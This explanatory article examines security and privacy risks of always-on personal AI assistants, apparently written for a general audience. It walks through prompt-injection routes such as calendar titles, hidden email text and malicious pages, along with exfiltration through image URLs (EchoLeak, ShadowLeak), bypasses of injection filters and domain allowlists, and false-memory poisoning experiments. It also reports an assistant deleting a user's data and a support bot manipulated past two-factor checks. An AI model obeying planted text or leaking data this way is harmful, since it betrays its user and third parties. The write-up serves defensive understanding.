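# Security and privacy risks of personal AI assistants that monitor news and user activity

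## What does an assistant that watches and acts have access to?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that has access to one person's accounts and data and can act for that person. It may read mail, check a calendar, fill in web forms, send messages and pay for things. In 2026 several companies released assistants that run all day. They keep reading after the user has closed the app, and they sometimes begin work without a new request. People use them to watch bills, sort mail and rebook flights. With the same access, an assistant can also leak private material or act on false information while its user is asleep or on a plane.

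### A model in a loop

A personal AI assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a mailbox or retain earlier conversations on its own, so an ordinary program, the wrapper, handles both. When a message arrives, the wrapper assembles text called the context: standing instructions, notes about the user, the recent conversation and the new message. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function the wrapper can run, such as searching mail or sending a message. The wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes the longer context back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool request. *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a freeCodeCamp tutorial, divides the path of a message into seven stages, but the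 cycle of model, tool and result is the part that matters here.

OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers, is a good example because much of it consists of plain text files. When a new session starts, OpenClaw copies several files from a workspace folder into the model's instructions, including operating rules, a persona and a profile of the user. Its core tools let the model read, write and edit files and run commands on the machine, unless the owner restricts them. With one setting, OpenClaw adds a message that arrives during a task to the context before the model's next step.

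The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the assistant relies on long-term memory, which consists of notes that it stores and reads again in later sessions. The template in OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* directs the model to read the logs for today and yesterday, plus a file of lasting facts, before it responds to anything, because "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity lives in these files." Anything saved in these files, true or false, is still there the next day.

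### Starting work without a request

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) described an assistant that could look through a calendar and brief its user on upcoming client meetings using recent news. It had its own computer and could use websites, but the user had to ask it to act. The newer assistants add background runs, scheduled turns in which the assistant reads its sources and may act without a request from the user.

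OpenClaw calls a background run a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a timer runs the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login) and sends it a fixed prompt as if it were a message from the user. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a code that the software hides, so the user never sees that a run took place. By default, the run happens inside the main conversation, with all its history in the context. Events such as the end of a long computing job can also trigger a run.

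What the assistant does on each run depends heavily on the wording of that fixed prompt. In January 2026, when the software was still called Clawdbot, the default in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) instructed the model to consider outstanding tasks and check on its owner occasionally during the day. The current default instead instructs it to follow a checklist if there is one and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. An owner who wants regular inbox or calendar reviews has to create a separate job for each. An assistant that "runs every half hour" might therefore check an empty list or read someone's entire mail, depending on a few lines of configuration.

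A user's request gives the assistant a reason to act, but in a background run the assistant has to find a reason in what it observes. A trigger is an observation that the assistant treats as a reason to act, such as a higher internet bill, a news report, or a period of silence. The assistant often finds triggers in material written by someone other than the user.

### The systems on offer in late 2026

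OpenClaw is the oldest and most open-ended of the three main examples. Its owner talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage, Slack or similar channels. Add-ons called skills, many of them by third parties, extend what it can read and do. The example list in OpenClaw's template includes Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive and contacts, text messages, a searchable copy of the user's WhatsApp chats, screenshots, home lighting, and frames or motion alerts from security cameras. The template also recommends leaving heartbeats on so the assistant can monitor inboxes and trigger camera captures. Each owner assembles a different set of skills, so access varies from one OpenClaw assistant to another.

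Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for phones and the web, with a free tier. It has its own browser and runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer reserved for one user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that users choose which services to connect and may, for example, let Muse read their mail but not send any. It can fill in forms, book travel, negotiate a bill and pay with a one-time card number. It keeps working after the user closes the app, returns when something changes, and makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. It asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate program, Sentinel, controls its access to the internet.

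OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September 2026. At launch, subscribers to the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could have one dot each (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). A dot has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), and its user can reach the same dot from ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In most of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot acts first and tells the user afterwards. In one, it notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, and Plus users in the United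 States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

Reviewers' accounts give a better sense of this access than the launch texts do. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, let a dot filter incoming Slack requests and mail. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request in Slack that Shipper had not yet read. To give this useful warning, the assistant had to combine information from a travel booking, a work chat and a calendar. Shipper also encountered dropped messages and frequent permission problems, and advised most people to wait. Ortiz, a long-standing sceptic of such products, tapped a tab in the app, finished the setup and began to receive observations without typing anything further.

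In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees found that a new dot had only its own computer and asked for each further tool when a task called for it, at a pace that felt natural. But according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, which can include personal information if the user has confided in the chatbot for two years. Granting permissions one at a time also makes the total harder to track, and twenty small, sensible permissions can add up to access that the user would have hesitated to grant all at once.

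Other companies sell similar assistants. Google announced Gemini Spark at its 2026 I/O conference, and in September Mehta and AssembleDebug's *Google could let Gemini punt tasks to Spark* (2026) described it as a beta for paying subscribers. By mid-October it could carry out background tasks in Gmail, Docs, Slides and Calendar, though Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026) noted that it was still unavailable in several regions and needed human supervision. xAI has Grok Bot, which runs recurring jobs called routines. According to its documentation, all of a user's bots share one cloud computer, so each bot can access the files, logged-in browser sessions and command-line credentials on it. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns that deleting a bot does not remove those files or sessions.

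### Lena's assistant

Lena, an invented reporter who travels for work, has an assistant that follows news from the city she is about to visit. Every half hour, it runs in the background and reads her mail, her calendar and her phone's location. Each evening, Lena sends it a check-in to confirm that all is well. If a check-in doesn't arrive, the assistant may write to her sister and her editor. A system that acts when expected check-ins stop is called a dead man's switch, after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go.

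Lena has let the assistant read only four sources and write to only two people, but her mailbox alone holds the names of people who talk to her in confidence, colleagues' unpublished drafts, and password-reset links for most of her other accounts. Her calendar and location together show whom she meets and where. The assistant's notes condense all of this into a few pages, so a thief who obtained them would not have to search through the sources.

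Nearly everything the assistant receives is also untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user could have written or altered. This includes the news, and also Lena's mail and calendar invitations, since anyone who has her address can send either. Only her location and check-ins come from Lena herself, and both depend on a phone that someone else might be holding.

### Who can do harm, and who can suffer it

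Lena is the obvious victim, but she can also cause harm, usually by being hasty. If she grants broad permissions and gives a vague instruction ("let people know if something seems wrong"), the assistant has to decide what counts as wrong and whom to tell. A user with worse motives could use the same tools against others, for instance by having the assistant log a housemate's movements on a home camera.

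The provider holds or handles most of the data. Meta states that it doesn't share conversations with Muse, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that Meta can by default use the queries people send to its models, and that users have to turn this off themselves. An assistant run at home still sends data to a model company unless the model also runs on the owner's hardware. OpenClaw's files stay on the owner's machine, but the freeCodeCamp tutorial begins with a key for Anthropic's commercial models, and with a setup like that the text of each email the assistant reads goes to the model company.

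Strangers can also put text into the assistant's context without a password or malicious software, because the assistant fetches what they write. Some may be wrong about the news. Others may attempt prompt injection, an attack in which untrusted content contains instructions that the assistant then follows. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that such assistants "could be taken advantage of" or exceed their instructions. He would like one but doesn't trust any on sale, and he thinks the large companies released them too early.

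An assistant can't readily tell its owner from someone else who has access to the owner's phone. OpenClaw can identify its owner by the number of a Telegram account, and by default it sends its alerts to that account as private messages. Anyone who has the unlocked phone can read the alerts and reply with orders. Voorhees notes that a dot's conversation is the same on every device the user owns. The person with Lena's phone might be a thief or a border officer, but for many other people it would be a partner or a parent.

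The people in the last group never installed an assistant. Lena's sister, editor and sources all appear in her mail, and the assistant reads, and may store, messages they meant for her. The guests at Meta's imaginary dinner party are in the same position, and a guest's dietary restriction can reveal an illness or a religion. OpenAI is working on dots that join meetings and take notes, which would add the other participants to this group. None of these people can see or delete what the assistant has kept about them.

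### Data gets out, the wrong act, no act

Three different things can go wrong with Lena's assistant, and a remedy for one may well worsen another.

Private data can leak because of an attacker or because of a setting. By default, OpenClaw sends the results of a heartbeat only to the owner's private messages. The owner can have it send them to the most recent conversation instead, even if that is a group, so an alert about Lena's hotel might go to a chat with thirty colleagues.

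The assistant may do the wrong thing even when nobody attacks it. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw assistant access to her email, and it deleted data she had not meant to lose. She posted about it on X, and Axios cited the case in its report on Muse. For Lena, a similar mistake would be the assistant telling her sister that Lena is missing when Lena is at dinner with a dead phone.

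The assistant may also fail to act, a risk that gets much less attention. When a routine or other background work in Grok Bot needs the user's approval, the request expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't carry out the action. This is a sensible precaution against unwanted purchases, but it would be a serious defect in a dead man's switch, because the person who should approve the message is the one who has stopped responding. OpenClaw can also miss a run. It skips heartbeats outside the hours the owner has set or when it can't work out where to send the result, and it postpones or skips them while the assistant is busy with other work. There is no backup timer if the owner has switched off the scheduler, and a home installation needs a computer that stays on.

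This kind of failure is also the hardest to notice. A successful background run that finds nothing produces no message, so on Lena's phone it looks the same as a run that never happened.

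## How can text that the assistant reads take control of it?

Lena's phone can stay silent even when an outsider has taken over a background run. The outsider can do this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in ordinary language where the assistant will read them, and needs neither her password nor a virus. The attack works because of the way a language model takes in text.

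### One row of tokens

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one to a number. Everything in the context, from Lena's standing instructions to an email returned by a tool, reaches the model as one long row of numbers. Wrappers usually insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins. But the markers are tokens in the same row, and nothing forces the model to treat the text after one marker as a command and the text after another as only information. Developers train models to favour instructions from the right place, though the training does not guarantee that they will. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

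Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into a template, so a visitor who types part of a command into the "name" box can get the database to run it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and other text through the same input, so this defense isn't available.

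Developers also can't just train a model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads. If Lena asks her assistant to register her for a conference, it has to follow the registration instructions in the organiser's email. That email differs from an attack because Lena would want the result, but the assistant often can't tell this from the text alone.

Whether an attack works also depends partly on chance, because models don't produce the same output every time. A planted instruction may fail on one run and work on the next. An attacker can also phrase the same instruction in endless ways, as Willison points out. An assistant that reads its mail 48 times a day gives an attacker who keeps trying many chances to succeed.

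### How planted text gets in

An attacker can easily get text to an assistant that reads all day. Nassi, Cohen and Yair's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini that needed only a simple instruction in the subject line of an invitation or an email. The paper set out to disprove the belief that attacks on commercial AI systems require inside knowledge, expensive hardware or expertise in machine learning.

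On web pages and social feeds, the attacker doesn't have to know that Lena exists. A post that mentions the city she is about to visit will reach every assistant that follows news from that city. The planted words might be in a comment under an honest article. They can also be invisible to people. For example, readers can't see text that matches the background colour, but an assistant often receives the underlying text of a page or message, which includes the hidden words.

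An assistant with its own browser also weakens the protection of the Same-Origin Policy, a browser rule that stops code from one website from reading a user's data on another. The rule normally prevents a hostile page in one tab from reading the webmail in the next. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate zone of trust, and the assistant's conversation history as another. Problems arise when material passes between these zones without a check. If the assistant reads the hostile page and is also logged in to the webmail, text on the page can influence what the assistant does in the webmail. The Same-Origin Policy doesn't apply because the page's code never reaches the webmail.

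In the summer of 2026 the security firm Zenity showed that it could hijack five AI browsers by email. Notebookcheck quotes Stav Cohen, who leads a research team at Zenity, as saying that such a browser "acts on the Web as your employee", with its logins already in place. Cohen advises assuming that someone will hijack the agent and removing any access it doesn't need.

### The user's own permissions

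Suppose a stranger emails Lena an invitation to a press briefing, with a paragraph below the signature addressed to any AI system that processes the message. The email has no effect until the next half hour, when the timer starts a background run. The model requests new mail, the mail tool returns the whole message, and the wrapper adds it to the context. If the last paragraph influences the model enough, the next text it produces is a request to search the mailbox for a particular name. The wrapper checks the assistant's permissions and allows the search, because Lena permitted mailbox searches when she set the assistant up. The wrapper adds the results to the context, and the cycle continues with the assistant following the stranger's instructions.

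Every check in this chain has worked. The mail service received a valid login from a program it recognizes, and the wrapper ran only a tool that Lena had approved. Neither has any information about who caused the request. Security engineers call a program like the assistant a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Unless there is some further flaw, even a skilled attacker can do only what Lena has given the assistant permission to do.

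### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an assistant can be used to steal data. An assistant is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. There is nothing to steal if it has no access to private data, and an attacker can't give it instructions if it reads no untrusted content. If it can't send data out, an attacker may still be able to steer it but can't collect anything.

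A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector let a model read both the owner's private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file. It also let the model propose changes where the public could see them. A stranger could file a report with instructions for the model to put the private code in one of those proposed changes.

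Lena's assistant meets the first two conditions. It reads her mail, calendar and location, and most of what it reads comes from other people. The third condition, outside communication, looks doubtful because Lena lets it write only to her sister and her editor, and neither is trying to steal her data. She would be fairly safe if sending messages were the only form of outside communication.

But the assistant also requests web pages to follow the news, and each request is itself a message to whoever runs the server.

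### How links and images carry data out

When someone uses a search engine, the web address usually includes the search words, and the server can record the whole address. A hijacked assistant can leak private text in the same way. It adds the text, such as the name of one of Lena's sources, to an address on the attacker's server and requests that page. The server logs the name when it receives the request, even if the page is blank.

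An assistant without a browsing tool can still leak private text if the program that displays its answers loads images. The model writes an image address with the private text attached, and the chat window sends that text out when it fetches the image. A link works similarly, but someone has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a case from February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and place what it found inside a link, in characters that the user couldn't see. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links.

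Amazon's remedy is typical. Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers found attacks of this general kind between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He observes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The model could still follow planted instructions. This is a sensible fix for a company that controls the whole product, but it does much less for an OpenClaw owner who adds a mail skill from one developer and a browsing skill from another, because no single vendor can see the combination.

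Blocking every channel through which data can leave is also difficult, as Microsoft found in 2025. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, discovered a chain of weaknesses in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an email with planted instructions. When Copilot later draws on that email, it retrieves other material that the employee has access to and puts it into the address of an image. Outlook or Teams fetches the image as soon as the answer appears, which sends the material out without anyone having to click.

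*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three defences. The email's wording evaded Microsoft's filter for detecting prompt injections. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format, which puts the address apart from the linked words. Finally, Copilot could load content only from a list of approved domains. The attackers' server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams address was, and the attackers could get the data out by making that address fetch the image on Copilot's behalf.

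Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account and without any action by the victim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft repaired the service and said it knew of no use of the flaw against customers.

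The same work describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Instructions hidden in an email directed the research agent to find sensitive details in the inbox and visit a web address that contained them. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests. ShadowLeak is especially relevant to assistants that run in the cloud, because the request left from OpenAI's servers, where security software on the user's computer or an employer's network could not have recorded it.

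Anthropic tried a stricter rule in Claude, whose tool for reading web pages opens only addresses that the user has typed or the companion search tool has returned. A planted instruction therefore can't make Claude add private text to an address and visit it. Willison admired the design but reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it. More generally, an assistant limited to permitted addresses can still leak information through its choice of which pages to visit. An attacker who controls ten permitted pages, one for each digit, can learn a six-digit login code from the order of six visits.

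Lena would be safer if her assistant could open only a short list of established news sites, because a stranger can't read their server logs. Even then, a trusted domain can pass requests along to other servers, as happened in EchoLeak. Data could also leak through messages to her two approved contacts, because many messaging programs fetch a linked page to show a preview. A link in a message to her editor could therefore carry private data to a third party before the editor reads the message. Her assistant has the whole trifecta, although she would probably have said that it could write to only two people.

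### Harm without stolen data

The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, so an assistant without all three parts can still do damage. An attacker who wants to destroy or disrupt something needs only an assistant that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can change things. The assistant doesn't have to send anything back. OpenClaw's core tools can edit files and run commands on the owner's machine, so an attacker could plant text that tells the assistant to delete a folder. Summer Yue's assistant deleted data without any attacker being involved, and a deletion caused by an attack would look much the same to the owner. If an assistant controls lights, heating or a door lock, an attacker could tamper with those too.

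The two approved contacts of Lena's assistant are also targets. Planted text might cause the assistant to tell her sister that Lena has been hurt. It might also cause the assistant to treat a missed check-in as normal and stay silent, which no restriction on outgoing data would prevent. If the assistant copied the planted instruction into its long-term memory, the instruction could also affect later runs.

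One of the attacks on Gemini that Nassi, Cohen and Yair published in August 2025 fits the trifecta poorly. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks it into stages. ("Promptware" is the researchers' word for planted text that acts as malware.) The attacker shared a Google Calendar event with the victim and put instructions in its title. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming events, the title entered the assistant's context along with the rest of the calendar. The instructions were to wait until the victim typed an ordinary word of thanks, then open a Zoom meeting link. The phone joined the meeting and began streaming video of the victim.

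The assistant opened a link, which is usually harmless, and the phone's camera supplied the private data. The assistant never had access to the video, so an audit of what the model could read would have missed this. The delay also matters because the link opened just after the victim had typed something, when a response from the phone would seem natural.

The attack worked only if the victim asked about the calendar and the assistant retrieved the right event. Background runs remove much of this uncertainty. Lena's assistant reads her calendar every half hour whether she asks or not, so an invitation sent at midnight could take effect by half past twelve. Nassi, Cohen and Yair shared their work with Google. They wrote that, as of early 2025, they believed applications built on language models were more exposed to promptware than to attacks on memory errors, the programming mistakes behind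 many traditional break-ins. The record of Meta's Muse in 2026 suggests something rather different.

### The Muse flaws

Four reports of security flaws in Muse appeared between September and November 2026. Three of them describe ordinary software faults, not prompt injection as headlines about a "hijacked" assistant might suggest. The public information doesn't show whether the fourth involved prompt injection.

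On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that an undocumented setting determined where the app sent speech for transcription. Malicious software already running on the Mac could change that setting and capture the token, a digital pass that gave control of the assistant. Wardle used a captured session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta removed the setting within a day, and David Singleton of Meta stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. That is true of the flaw alone, but Wardle replied that an attacker could first trick a user into pasting a command that installs the malicious software. The attack did not involve the model, but the assistant's permissions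 made the stolen token more valuable than the password to a dictation app would be.

Four days later The Information reported on another flaw, which an outside researcher had found through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report faults. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), Meta first rated it third-highest of five severity levels and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. The report doesn't explain how the attack worked. The new warning might suggest that user behaviour or untrusted content played a part, but that is guesswork.

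The third report concerned flaws that Meta's engineers had found before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability in Muse Immediately Before Launch*, drew on internal posts and an anonymous source at the company. Some of the flaws were in the Linux software that separates each user's virtual machine from the computer it runs on, and at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive Meta databases. The attacker would have been a customer, and the potential victims were Meta and, through the shared hardware, other customers. Teams began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and continued for several weeks. The source called some of the protections "half-baked". This is one person's view, but Meta's own posts confirm the rush. The company offers $300,000 to anyone who finds another escape from a virtual machine.

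The November case looks most like a prompt injection, since Muse only had to open a malicious web page. On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published a demonstration in which such a page copied a user's chats and stored memories to an outside server, and could also alter them, without any request for approval. Meta had prepared for a hijacked agent and had described its precautions on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the team as aiming to "assume the agent may be under attack and limit the potential damage".

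KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a German article written with AI assistance, gives the clearest account of the sequence:

1. Muse used the Chromium browser to turn web pages into PDF files. A fault in the browser allowed the malicious page to run code during the export, inside the container, a sealed-off part of the virtual machine where the agent works.
2. Sentinel, the program that controls Muse's access to the internet, put certain outgoing requests in the wrong category and let them through. This is how the chats and memories got out.
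3. A fault in Linux then let the researchers leave the container and take control of the whole virtual machine, including the stored logins and Sentinel itself.

The break-in stopped at that one user's machine. On this account, the attacker got in through a browser fault and did not have to persuade the model. The Hacker News mentions the fault only in connection with the later takeover of the machine, so the claim that it also enabled the first theft, of the chats, depends on KIberblick. NebuSec's comment that each of Muse's controls worked as designed is hard to reconcile with Sentinel's misjudgment of the requests. It might be fairer to say that each layer failed separately and none made up for another's failure.

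NebuSec said Muse's team had fixed all the weaknesses before publication. Meta had neither confirmed the fixes nor commented when The Hacker News published its report.

Whether an attack fools the model or exploits a faulty browser affects the remedy more than the harm to Lena. Better training might help a model resist planted instructions, but it can't fix a fault in a PDF exporter, which needs a software update. The two kinds of attack can also work together. A malicious page is harmless until the assistant opens it, and an instruction planted in an email can get the assistant to do so.

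### Attacks on real users

All the cases of planted text described so far come from researchers, and none of the sources documents a criminal using planted text to rob the owner of a personal assistant. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated the Gemini attack, ShadowLeak's success rate comes from controlled tests, and neither Aim Labs nor Microsoft knew of anyone who had used EchoLeak against a customer. NebuSec worked in a laboratory, but its write-up leaves open whether anyone had reached real users' data through the same faults before Meta fixed them.

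A similar series of Instagram account thefts in 2026 did have real victims. Meta used an AI assistant to help people recover lost accounts. According to the security newsletter BagheeraAltered, attackers got past two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many accounts require, by chatting with the assistant. They resold short, sought-after usernames on Telegram within minutes and took over the dormant account of the Obama White House. Meta patched the weakness and denied that its systems had been breached, but HEAL Security reports that other researchers disputed this.

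But these attackers typed their requests straight into a company's support chat rather than hiding text in something a victim's own assistant would later read, so the thefts aren't evidence of prompt injection in the sense used here. They do show that criminals will manipulate an AI system when doing so gives them access to something valuable and takes little effort.

The lack of confirmed victims is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Vendors fixed several of these flaws before the details became public, which is a success of the research. All-day assistants are also new, and there were far fewer such targets before September. The Express Tribune cites an estimate that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves its traces on the provider's servers, where the victim can't look for them, so "no known exploitation" means that the provider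 hasn't found any.

Muse does give its users a record of the assistant's actions, as Columbus notes. Such a record would help Lena notice a deleted folder or an unexpected message, but it would help much less with a mailbox search and a visit to a news page, because her assistant does both every half hour.

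## Can background reading plant false beliefs without any instruction?

A false statement can steer an assistant even when it contains no instruction. Suppose a local news site wrongly reports that only one taxi company at an airport is safe, and two other sites repeat the story. Lena's assistant reads all three in the background. That evening she asks it to save anything useful from the day, and it saves the claim. A week later, she arrives at the airport and asks how to get to her hotel, and the assistant recommends that company. Lena never saw the articles, and a filter for hidden commands would not have flagged them because they contained no commands.

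Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested this route on OpenClaw. They call the result silent memory pollution.

### One conversation for the user and the background runs

The heartbeat shares the user's main conversation by default, so information moves both ways between background runs and the chat. A background run at eleven can use what Lena wrote at breakfast, and her question at lunch goes to the model along with whatever that run read. The chat window doesn't show her the pages and messages that the tools returned. The design is useful because an assistant with the conversation in its context can pick out the news that matters to her.

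Zhang and colleagues divide the path of a false claim into exposure, memory and behaviour. Exposure happens when the assistant reads the claim during a background run. The claim is then in the session's context, which serves as short-term memory, and it may go no further. But if the assistant writes it into its notes, the claim enters long-term memory and outlasts the session. The last stage, behaviour, is when the assistant relies on the claim in an answer or action.

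The claim usually loses its source. When Lena asks her assistant to look something up, the answer will probably include a link she can check. A note from a background run may contain only the claim, so a week later it looks the same as something Lena said herself. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering.

### News feeds compared with mail, chat and social platforms

The danger exists for anything a background run reads. Zhang and colleagues rated six kinds of source, including these four:

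| Source | How often the assistant reads it | Signs of credibility | Possible harm | Cost to the attacker | Chance of escaping notice | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | High | Medium | Critical | Low | Medium | Targeted |
| Slack or Discord | High | High | Critical | Low | Low | Targeted |
| Social platforms | High | High | Medium | Low | High | Passive |
| News feeds | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Passive |

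These ratings are the researchers' worst-case judgments, not measurements. "Passive" means the attacker publishes something once and waits for assistants to find it. Attackers can do this through both news feeds and social platforms, and the user is unlikely to notice the false item in either. Getting a false story into a news feed is harder than posting on a forum, though, which is one reason the team chose a social platform for its experiments. The medium rating for harm may be too low for someone like Lena, who chooses routes and hotels partly based on the news.

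### The experiment

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where AI agents write most of the posts. Testing false posts there would have exposed other people's assistants to them, so the team built an isolated copy called MissClaw. Five OpenClaw assistants read posts on MissClaw. They used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same tools, and differed only in the text file describing their persona: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical.

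The team wrote nine scenarios. In three, a post recommended a known vulnerable version of a real software package. In three others, the post promoted one of two fictional cryptocurrency products and left out a serious flaw. In the last three, it praised research papers that don't exist. After the background run, the assistant received an ordinary question, such as which version to install. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each answer had followed the false post, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

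In the first study, the question came right after the background run, in the same session. The study varied who had written the post (a moderator or an ordinary member) and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement mattered more. When at least one comment expressed doubt, the success rate fell sharply, even if a moderator had written the post. An attacker can produce agreement by opening a few extra accounts.

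With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the attack succeeded in 61% of trials against the bold persona, 58% against the cheerful one and 50% against the curious and wise ones. It succeeded in 17% of trials against the sceptical persona, so a few lines telling the model to ask for sources made a large difference but did not stop the attack entirely.

Access to web search was much less dependable. The model could decide whether to search, and the bold persona's success rate in the financial scenarios rose from 67% to 92%. The products were fictional, so nothing on the web could have revealed their flaws.

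### What the assistant saved

The second study tested whether a false claim could outlast the session. After the background run, the assistant did some unrelated tasks, and the user then asked it, with varying firmness, to save notes. None of these requests mentioned the false post. The team closed the session, opened a new one and asked the question there. A third study repeated this with one false post among nineteen harmless ones, in a feed that kept growing.

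| How the user asked for notes | One post: saved | One post: later influence | Same, with web search | One in twenty: saved | One in twenty: later influence | Same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
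| Request to review the whole session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

In the first row, where a new session started without a saved note, the assistants never gave the answer the attacker wanted, so the note must account for the later failures. Nothing carried over to a new session unless the user asked for notes, so a careful user who ends each day by having the assistant review and save everything is the most exposed.

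Web search reduced the highest rate of later influence from 76% to 42%. The rate fell from 73% to 20% in the financial scenarios, but only from 80% to 60% in the software scenarios, even though public security advisories would have corrected the mistake. Search could help only if the model looked for the correct information and then used it instead of its own note.

Mixing the false post with harmless ones greatly weakened the attack. OpenClaw also trims old tool results from the context, which may have weakened it further. Even so, the claim got into memory in 29% of runs after the firmest request and influenced 18% of later answers. The percentages fit 45 runs per row, one for each persona and scenario, so 18% is eight runs and 11% is five. The odd dip in the fourth row probably means little with so few runs.

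The results come from one small model and the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A stronger model might check more, and a determined attacker might write better posts than the fixed ones in the study. The financial scenarios are a harsh test because the assistant had no independent facts to compare with the post. Most importantly for Lena, every false claim came from a social post, so the rates may not apply to news articles, which have no approving comments beneath them.

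### How a rumour becomes a fact

Repetition by several outlets might have the same effect as approving comments. *LaunderBench* (2026) includes ten real cases in which an unsourced Wikipedia edit spread to other pages. In six of them, Wikipedia later cited those pages as evidence. When models saw only the pages that repeated the claim, GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of the ten claims as established and Claude Opus accepted one. Adding a page about the claim's origin reduced those numbers to one and zero. Ten cases is a small sample, and a model may remember a famous hoax from its training, but the result suggests that an assistant needs to know where a story started as well as how many sites carry it.

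Journalists often word uncertain claims cautiously, but an assistant may drop that caution when it saves the claims to memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into short facts for later use. Kwon gave them a tentative remark that a user, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote it as a definite statement every time, while a system that stored the original words never did. An AI agent that controlled access to files then relied on the rewritten statement and let Alice do things she had no permission to do.

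Kwon next varied the wording that the agent saw. Naming a source made little difference on most models, and a forged reference to an official record had no more effect than a bare assertion. Words such as "probably" made the models much more careful, but most of them treated a claim marked "reportedly" almost like a plain statement. This is a problem for an assistant that reads news, where "reportedly" is common.

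This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated their notes and the agent made no mistakes. When it appeared elsewhere, the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Similarly, Lena's assistant could store a correct report that a bridge is closed and still be routing her around it in spring, after the bridge has reopened.

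### What OpenClaw has changed

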